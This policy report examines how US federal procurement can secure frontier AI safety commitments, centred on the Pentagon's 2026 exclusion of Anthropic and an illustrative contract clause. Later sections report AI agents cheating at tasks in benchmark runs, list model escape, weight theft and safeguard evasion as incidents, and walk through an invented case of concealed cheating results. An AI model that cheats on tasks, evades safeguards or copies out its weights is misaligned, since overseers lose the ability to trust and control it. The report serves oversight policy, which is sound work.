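The Pentagon's $200 million agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were other transactions for prototypes, so officials had to negotiate any safety commitments themselves. The prototype stage may be the best time to ask for them, because officials will probably have less power to obtain them if they wait until production. If the Pentagon chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production contract without holding a new competition. By then its staff may depend on the system, and the developer may no longer fear that a rival will win the work.

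The government also has little leverage when it makes small purchases. Federal cardholders can generally buy products worth up to $15,000 without a competition and with few of the standard contract clauses. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, so one such purchase could cover 62 employees for a year. Free accounts don't require a card at all. Agencies can prohibit unapproved tools, but if an employee just accepts a website's terms of service, no one negotiates safety terms with the developer.

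The best evidence on how governments end up with too little leverage comes from American cities. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that cities often acquired AI through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or another government's existing contract. These routes could bypass the competition and negotiation in which officials would normally ask about risk. Some cities responded by requiring a separate AI review for every tool, whatever its price.

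Vendors often refused to answer officials' basic questions. Johnson and colleagues heard of companies that would not explain how accurate their systems were for different groups or whether they would train models on city data. Many claimed that the information was proprietary. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and an official used that policy to reject a vendor that withheld performance data. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, so purchases often went ahead despite poor answers.

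The study was small and over-represented large cities, and a federal department can offer a vendor far more business than a city can. But the study's findings about authority probably apply to federal agencies too, because a reviewer can credibly threaten a vendor with a lost sale only if colleagues cannot buy the product over the reviewer's objection.

### When does a small customer still have leverage?

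A developer may care about losing federal business for reasons besides the lost sales. Supporters of using procurement to improve AI safety can cite reputation, classified work, the influence of prime contractors, and the convenience of one set of rules for all customers.

#### Reputation

Exclusion could cost a developer far more in private business than in federal sales. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes similar warnings in the company's prospectus. Nolan adds that, according to the prospectus, the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra contract protections.

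If exclusion cost a developer $2 billion in private sales at a 25% profit margin, the developer would lose $500 million in profit. That is more than the total cost of exclusion in the earlier example, and enough to make accepting the outside evaluator worthwhile even without any federal profit.

Anthropic's warnings do not prove that losses on this scale are likely. A company has reason to emphasise the harm it faces when it wants a court to act quickly, and to disclose every serious risk when it is selling shares. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026 while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the exclusion did not stop private customers from buying.

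An exclusion should affect a developer's reputation more when customers can learn something about the product from it. A bank that uses the same model as an agency would probably worry if the agency excluded the developer for faking a security test, but might care much less if the exclusion came from a dispute over military use. Companies that sell to the government could react strongly in either case if they feared that using the model would endanger their own contracts.

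#### Classified work

Some developers may value classified work for more than its profit, because it can lead to larger defence contracts and give them access to intelligence about the groups trying to steal their models. A developer might agree to stricter security or outside inspections to get that access, particularly since it would need much of the same security to handle classified information.

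The government has leverage over a developer if the developer wants the work and several approved rivals can do it. It has less leverage once it relies on one model for an important operation, because officials are likely to grant a waiver rather than interrupt the work. Classified access may also matter little to a developer that objects to military uses or already gets good security advice elsewhere.

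#### Prime contractors that copy federal terms

A federal condition could spread through prime contractors to companies that never deal with the government. A consultancy that must obtain test reports for its federal projects may request them for all its projects. If hundreds of contractors made the same request, a developer would have a good reason to produce one standard report.

This may not happen by itself because, as the Coalition's comments show, each contractor has little power when it negotiates alone, and developers can refuse unusual terms. It is more likely if the government provides identical wording that developers can accept once for all contractors. The wording also needs to apply to enough contracts that developers cannot ignore the companies asking for it. TMTPost reports that 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, so a few federal contractors would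 have little influence.

#### One compliance system for every customer

A developer may extend a federal requirement to all its customers because running two systems would be more expensive. This is most likely for work it does once per model. If it tests whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, every buyer of that model can benefit from the result. Better protection for a shared store of model weights also protects private customers.

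Product settings are much easier to separate, because a developer can give the government a version with different filters, data storage or usage rules and leave its public chatbot unchanged. Ward & Berry warned that GSA's first draft could lead vendors to create costly "government-only" versions. The government would then get the terms it wanted, but they wouldn't affect anyone else.

An existing law or industry practice can also make a federal condition easier for a developer to accept. A developer that already has to publish a safety framework under California's SB 53 could give agencies a copy with almost no extra work. Agencies could easily obtain such a condition, but it would change little at first. The condition would matter more if the developer later wanted to drop the practice, because it would then have to give up its federal customers too.

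## What does the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. No other frontier developer appears to have faced such a severe penalty from a federal buyer. The case tests what federal purchasing power can do to a developer's safeguards when the buyer objects to them.

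### Two limits and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let them use it for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or enforce the terms technically.

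In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. GSA included a similar term in the March draft of its AI clause but later dropped it.

Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely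 about who should set the limits.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and he raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither post cited legal authority.

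The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes with different wording

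Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2011, when Congress worried about attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into, or otherwise subvert a national security system. Just Security calls it a tailored authority for protecting the country's most sensitive military systems.

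The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon can use it, and it covers a wider range of information technology. It refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

Under either law, the official must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the decision, unless the matter is urgent.

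Legal challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in a federal trial court in California over section 3252 and the orders posted on social media. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military AI purchases during a war.

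### Why the appeals court upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

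Press reports in the court record linked that dispute to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An Anthropic executive had reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor involved. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use.

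The main legal question was whether a supplier that openly restricts its own product "manipulates" it. Katsas thought so. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, explains that he defined the word as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which does not require a bad motive.

Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for models already installed. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. He also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable, less intrusive option than a complete break with Anthropic, because investigating each contractor's use of Claude separately would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

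The Pentagon claimed urgency and gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the decision. The court held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, received a response and refused on 3 June to change its decision. The court also held that, given the need to act quickly, a chance to respond after the exclusion satisfied the Constitution's due process requirements.

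Anthropic's free speech claim failed too. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She read it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive, deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

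Henderson's argument from the surrounding words is more persuasive on whether an open contract restriction is a form of manipulation. The majority could point to a real difference between the statutes, since Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2011 and "any person" in 2018, but that wording determines only who can create the risk.

### The California ruling

In the California case, Lin had set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She held that the older law covers covert acts or hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She ruled for the company on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

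Much of her ruling concerned how Claude works. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. The company submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version is a separate model, and the department and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that this worry could not justify acting without notice, because the department decides when to install a new version.

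Lin also found serious procedural failures. Hegseth had said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record did not show that anyone had examined them. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban defence contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

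On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in their posts, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply Claude and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation.

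The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, section 3252, so the two rulings do not conflict over what that statute means. But the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, while Lin found that its public criticism was a substantial cause. She read one government filing as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion, because officials feared that Anthropic might alter future models whatever the contract allowed. If she read it correctly, the refusal cannot fully explain the exclusion.

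The section 4713 exclusion remains in force at the Pentagon, but Lin ruled against most of the civilian agencies that had cut off Claude on the president's order. The ruling helps explain how GSA could expand its agreement for Claude in October.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

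On 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Supply-chain exclusion or debarment?

The Pentagon probably could not have debarred Anthropic. Debarment requires a listed cause, usually some form of misconduct, and refusing a proposed contract term is not on the list. The test under the supply-chain statutes is future risk, so an official can use them against a company that has done nothing wrong.

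| | Exclusion under section 4713 | Exclusion under section 3252 | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that any person may manipulate an information technology product | A risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A listed cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract |
| Decision-maker | The head of the agency | The Secretary of War or a few other senior officials | A suspending and debarring official |
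| Notice | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent | To Congress; the Constitution may also require notice to the company | A proposal that stops new awards immediately, then 30 days to respond |
| Standard of proof | No set standard of evidence; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same written finding | A preponderance of the evidence |
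| Length | No fixed end | No fixed end | Usually no more than three years |
| Reach | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered technology | Contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | New awards throughout the executive branch, and many subcontracts |
| Court review | The D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | A federal trial court | A federal trial court |
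| Route to reinstatement | Persuade the official to reconsider, or win in court | Persuade the official to reconsider, or win in court | Show that the company has reformed, or sign an administrative agreement |

An official in a hurry has good reason to prefer a supply-chain exclusion to debarment. A secretary who uses section 4713 does not have to weigh the company's reforms or hold a hearing on disputed facts, as a debarring official might have to, and judges will defer heavily to a finding about national security.

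Supply-chain exclusion also covers subcontractors better than debarment does. The government argued in California that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would still let other contractors build Claude into military systems. Lin replied that debarment rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the government's concern had some basis, because those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include an ordinary version of Claude.

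A supply-chain exclusion is still narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. According to a post by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation allowed defence contractors to keep using Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. The department said they could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the work.

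Hegseth could more simply have ended the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic for convenience and bought from another developer, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. For subcontractors, the Pentagon could have written a restriction into future contracts. A Lawfare article on the case argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

### What happened to Anthropic, its rivals and the Pentagon

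Anthropic does not appear to have dropped either prohibition in response to the threat, even after losing in the D.C. Circuit. This fits the bargaining model, in which a developer with little federal revenue refuses a condition it considers very burdensome.

Anthropic lost some business before Lin's injunction. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of government actions would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

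Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's later growth, because her injunction had suspended the wider ban after four weeks. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity could have done far more damage than an exclusion by the Pentagon alone, so it gave the government the most leverage, but it had no legal basis. Read literally, it would have covered the large cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, because they also sell to the military.

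Rival developers were willing to take the work. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, so his account is weak evidence of how much protection the deal provides. But Hegseth's January policy required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, which left OpenAI little room to insist on prohibitions beyond existing law.

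The government does not appear to have published an estimate of what it cost to remove Claude. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove it. Several trade associations told the California court that their members faced "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to re-engineer products they sold to the Pentagon. These groups supported Anthropic, but the problems they describe are usual when replacing a model that many other products depend on.

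Parts of the government also continued to want Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it, according to news reports cited by Lin. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the department that excluded Anthropic was not united behind the exclusion.

### May a buyer refuse a supplier's limits?

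The government's best argument is that a military has to know in advance whether its equipment will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. A commander could not sensibly plan an urgent operation if it depended on that call. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. It also argues that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war.

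This is a convincing reason to buy from someone else, and Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. It is a weaker reason for labelling Anthropic a security risk, because the company had disclosed its limits before the Pentagon relied on them. The government also conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition would let the Pentagon designate almost any developer.

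Critics fear that officials will use this discretion to punish companies for their safeguards. CCIA argues that the ruling turns a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a federal procurement tool that could be used to coerce companies. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

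The case also gives suppliers a reason to be less candid. Anthropic stated its limits openly, explained why it thought Claude was unreliable for certain tasks, and questioned how a contractor was using the model. Michael's memo cited the company's questions and public statements as evidence of risk. A supplier that kept its doubts private would have given the Pentagon less to use against it, but the military would have known less about the weaknesses of the model it was buying.

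GSA's AI clause could create the same problem. Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot to refuse more requests about computer attacks, which also blocks some legitimate security work. The clause may require the developer to report that the model has become less capable. An agency that wanted fewer refusals could then cite the report as evidence that the developer manipulates its product. Even though the developer had complied with its contract, its lawyers might advise it to describe the next change more vaguely.

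### The same power under a different policy

A future administration could use section 4713 to demand stronger safeguards. The D.C. Circuit's reading would help, because "any person" includes a thief or hacker who tampers with a model. If a developer protected its model weights so poorly that an outsider could alter the version an agency uses, the agency head could find a supply-chain risk and exclude the product until the developer improved its security. Section 4713, like the other purchasing tools, would be harder to apply to poor containment of an unreleased model.

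The next administration could then use the same statute to demand the opposite. For example, a secretary could exclude a developer in 2029 because outsiders can easily remove its model's refusals, and a successor could exclude it in 2033 because the developer will not remove them itself. Under the majority's reading, both could say they were protecting the agency from someone who might manipulate the model.

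Officials can likewise use contract clauses and debarment causes to penalize safety practices rather than require them. The law limits how they use these tools but mostly leaves the choice of policy to the administration in office.

Developers will take the risk of a reversal into account when they decide how to meet a federal safety condition. They have a reason to choose a separate filter for government customers, because it is easier to remove if the government changes its mind than a safeguard built into the training of every model. But the filter would not benefit anyone else who uses their models.

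## What would an enforceable AI safety clause look like?

On 11 May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed to President Trump that federal agencies contract only with developers that had completed a safety evaluation and received a "greenlight for release" (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, would develop the tests, which would cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

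### Who has proposed buying for safety?

The group's condition would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group also wanted developers to report incidents involving unreleased models, because outsiders had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos without permission. No duty in GSA's AI clause goes this far. The condition appears to cover models that no agency buys, so the legal doubts about company-wide conditions would apply to it.

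Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, took a milder approach by telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for checking frontier models before release (Mintz, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition*, 2026). A fellowship project aims to add independent assessment to that framework (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*).

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and apply it to contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the framework covers model weights, source code and the data used in development. The framework must also extend existing programmes such as CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that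 such rules give vendors a market incentive to protect their models from theft.

Section 1513 set no deadline for applying the framework. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect it to favour speed, because Hegseth declared in his January strategy memo that "speed wins". The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments in July weakened the programme that was supposed to include the new rules.

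Section 1533 of the same act requires a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but not until June 2027, with the first assessments due by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those used solely for research. A very powerful model with a few dozen users could therefore go unassessed.

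Two bills would go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on 2 June. Its detailed definition of an AI incident includes the theft of model weights and a model's attempt to copy its weights out of the developer's systems. An earlier bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have required civilian agencies to apply stricter safeguards to riskier purchases, according to *Senate Report 118-291*. It did not become law.

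Researchers have mostly proposed improving procurement paperwork. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. They want states to adopt standard AI clauses, review risky purchases more closely and require a fact sheet from every vendor. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats procurement as one of four market tools for governing AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks on companies. It does not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

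California has tried to use its own purchasing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026 and promised to "use every tool we have" (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026), but the order is modest. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that the state may add to its contracts (Ropes & Gray, *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework*, 2026). StateScoop reports that vendors would document their safeguards against misuse, including discrimination and privacy harms. The order covers vendors nationwide but leaves existing contracts alone and lacks the force of law (Akin, *Executive Order N-5-26*, 2026).

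Vendors would explain their own policies in the California certifications, so a company with weak safeguards could sign truthfully. The executive order also directs state agencies to review federal procurement designations and change the state's rules on contractor responsibility, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). Newsom signed the order less than four weeks after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The review could let California keep buying from a company that a federal agency has rejected.

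### A clause in five parts

None of these proposals includes a complete contract clause for frontier safety, so the wording below is this report's illustration. It covers the delivered model, any model that will replace it, and the security systems they share, because courts would probably accept that scope more readily than a duty covering every model. It applies only to developers above the spending and revenue thresholds in the May letter. A developer that sells through a reseller would sign the clause directly with GSA.

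#### A named, dated safety framework

> The following clause is this reference's own illustration: "The Contractor shall follow its Safety Framework of 1 February 2027 for the delivered model and any replacement. The framework must contain every test and limit in Schedule A. The Contractor shall not weaken it for these models without the Contracting Officer's written consent."

The date stops a developer from revising its promises after signing the contract. Schedule A, which the government writes, stops it from offering an empty framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) lists what a framework should contain for each type of risk: how the developer tests for it and why those tests are good enough, which results require a response, and when the developer must tell the federal authorities. For an AI agent, Schedule A might require the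 developer to hold back any update that cheats in more than 5% of test runs.

#### Notice of serious incidents

> The following clause is this reference's own illustration: "The Contractor shall search its records for serious incidents at least every 30 days and report each one to the Contracting Officer and CAISI within 72 hours of finding it. A timely report is not itself a breach."

Gillibrand's bill offers a good starting definition. It covers theft, attempted escape, tampering with training data or safety filters, and newly discovered behaviour such as evading safeguards or a greater ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it also counts credible evidence of attempted theft. Large developers probably face such attempts constantly, so a workable clause would cover only successful attacks and near misses.

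The monthly search fills a gap in GSA's clause, which does not require anyone to look for weakened safeguards. The last sentence is meant to protect candid developers, but it would not stop an agency head from citing a report as evidence of a supply-chain risk, because a contract clause cannot override the statute on such risks.

#### Evidence from an outside assessor

> The following clause is this reference's own illustration: "Before delivering a model or a major update, the Contractor shall submit to the Government an unredacted safety case and an unredacted review of it by an assessor on the Government's approved list."

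A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break one into four parts, which would look like this for an agent that fills in forms on government websites:

- **Objective:** the agent almost never submits false information or works around an access limit.
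- **Argument:** it rarely tries to, and a separate filter blocks most of the attempts that remain.
- **Evidence:** test results for the agent and the filter, with an explanation of how the developer obtained them.
- **Scope:** the argument holds for this model version, these websites and these permissions.

A safety case suits a purchase better than a safety framework does because it covers one system rather than a whole company. It also has to justify the framework's limits, not just show that the developer stayed within them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work and that critics think they can create false confidence. The agency should therefore treat the safety case as an argument to examine and compare with the agency's own test results.

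#### A certification limited to checkable facts

> A certification might read, in this reference's own wording, "I certify that the Contractor ran the Schedule A tests on model version [number] between [dates], that Attachment B reports every run, and that [assessor] received the access listed in Attachment C."

The developer uses the safety case, not the certification, to argue that the model is safe enough. Every statement in the certification should match a log or an access record.

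#### Remedies that rise with the breach

> A clause written for this reference as an illustration reads, "After a breach, the Contracting Officer may (1) require a corrective plan within ten days; (2) suspend use of the model and withhold up to 10% of each payment until the Contractor completes the plan; (3) terminate for cause; and (4) refer a knowing breach or concealment to the suspending and debarring official."

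The second step, withholding part of each payment, matters most in practice. An agency that relies on a model will hesitate to terminate the contract, and the developer knows this. Withholding costs the agency nothing and gives the developer a reason to finish the plan.

### Who would check compliance?

Checking this clause means finding out whether the developer followed its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation separates these two jobs in its August blueprint. The group would eventually let private assessors share the first but would always leave the second to the government.

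CAISI is the obvious federal candidate for the second. It already reviews some models before release, although Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) notes that it does so under voluntary agreements with developers. A contract could give CAISI's findings consequences without making it a regulator, because CAISI would report a failed test and the contracting officer would reject the update.

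CAISI would need more money and staff to do this well. The August blueprint calls for dedicated funding, special authority to hire government examiners, and an oversight team modelled on the one that supervises the largest banks. CAISI also answers to an administration that may be in a dispute with the company under review. The May letter suggests recusing reviewers from any agency that is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. That rule would have barred Pentagon staff from reviewing Claude in 2026.

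Private assessors are better placed than contracting officers to check what happens inside a company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. An assessor with such access could compare a certification with the raw test logs, which a contracting officer would probably never see.

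Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what the assessors may publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These limits are reasonable for a public report, which might otherwise explain how to defeat a safeguard. But they would be a serious problem for a contracting officer with two weeks to accept an update if the report arrived late and with a key passage missing. The illustrative clause therefore gives the government a complete copy.

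The assessors also work within a scope they agreed with the developer. METR serves both companies, so an agency that doubts its judgement has few alternatives. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks no healthy market for independent verification exists yet. If one develops, the group proposes that each developer choose one assessor and the government assign another. Until then, CAISI could repeat a sample of each assessor's tests.

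### What can a test measure?

Some kinds of bad behaviour are easy to count. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results on how often AI agents cheat at their tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Result under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Pass |
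| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail |

The differences are large enough for a contracting officer to act on. Google's two models also differ by a factor of almost eight, so an agency would learn little about the product from a judgement about the company. The certification therefore names a model version.

Even the best rate might be too high for some work. If an agency gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day and the rate held, it would cheat on about 80 of them. A single percentage can also hide how serious the cheating is, since skipping a tedious step and falsifying a safety record could each count as one instance of cheating.

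A cheating test doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, whether thieves could steal its weights, or what the developer's unreleased models do. Developers can also train a model to behave well in scenarios they know. CAISI could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and basing them on the agency's own work.

### One breach, from discovery to settlement

The following example is invented. A civilian agency signs a two-year, $48 million contract for an AI agent on 1 March 2027. Schedule A of the contract limits cheating to 5% of runs.

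| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2027 | Staff test a new version 500 times. It cheats in 60 runs, or 12%. A manager discards 200 runs as faulty, which leaves 9 cheating runs out of 300, or 3%. | The developer's manager |
| 7 September | An executive certifies that the attachment reports every run. The assessor has reviewed the attachment but not the raw logs. The agency starts using the new version. | The executive and the contracting officer |
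| 21 September | The assessor finds the missing runs during a routine check of the logs, and tells the developer and the agency. | The assessor |
| 23 September | The agency goes back to the old version and demands a corrective plan by 3 October. | The contracting officer |
| 19 October | CAISI repeats the test and finds cheating in 11% of runs. The agency rejects the new version and withholds 10% of each payment. | The contracting officer, on CAISI's advice |
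| 2 November | The developer discloses a message showing that the executive knew about the discarded runs. The agency refers the case. | The contracting officer |
| 16 November | The developer receives a pre-notice letter and stays eligible for awards while it responds. | The debarring official |
| 18 February 2028 | The developer signs a three-year administrative agreement. It removes the executive and lets an outside assessor see the test logs for all its models. | The debarring official and the developer |
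| Mid-2029 | The developer settles the False Claims Act case for double the government's loss. | The Justice Department |

The agency used the new version for 16 days and, at $2 million a month, paid about $1.07 million for it. Even if the court treated all of that as loss, a settlement at double the amount would be about $2.1 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. The administrative agreement matters much more because it also covers models the agency never bought.

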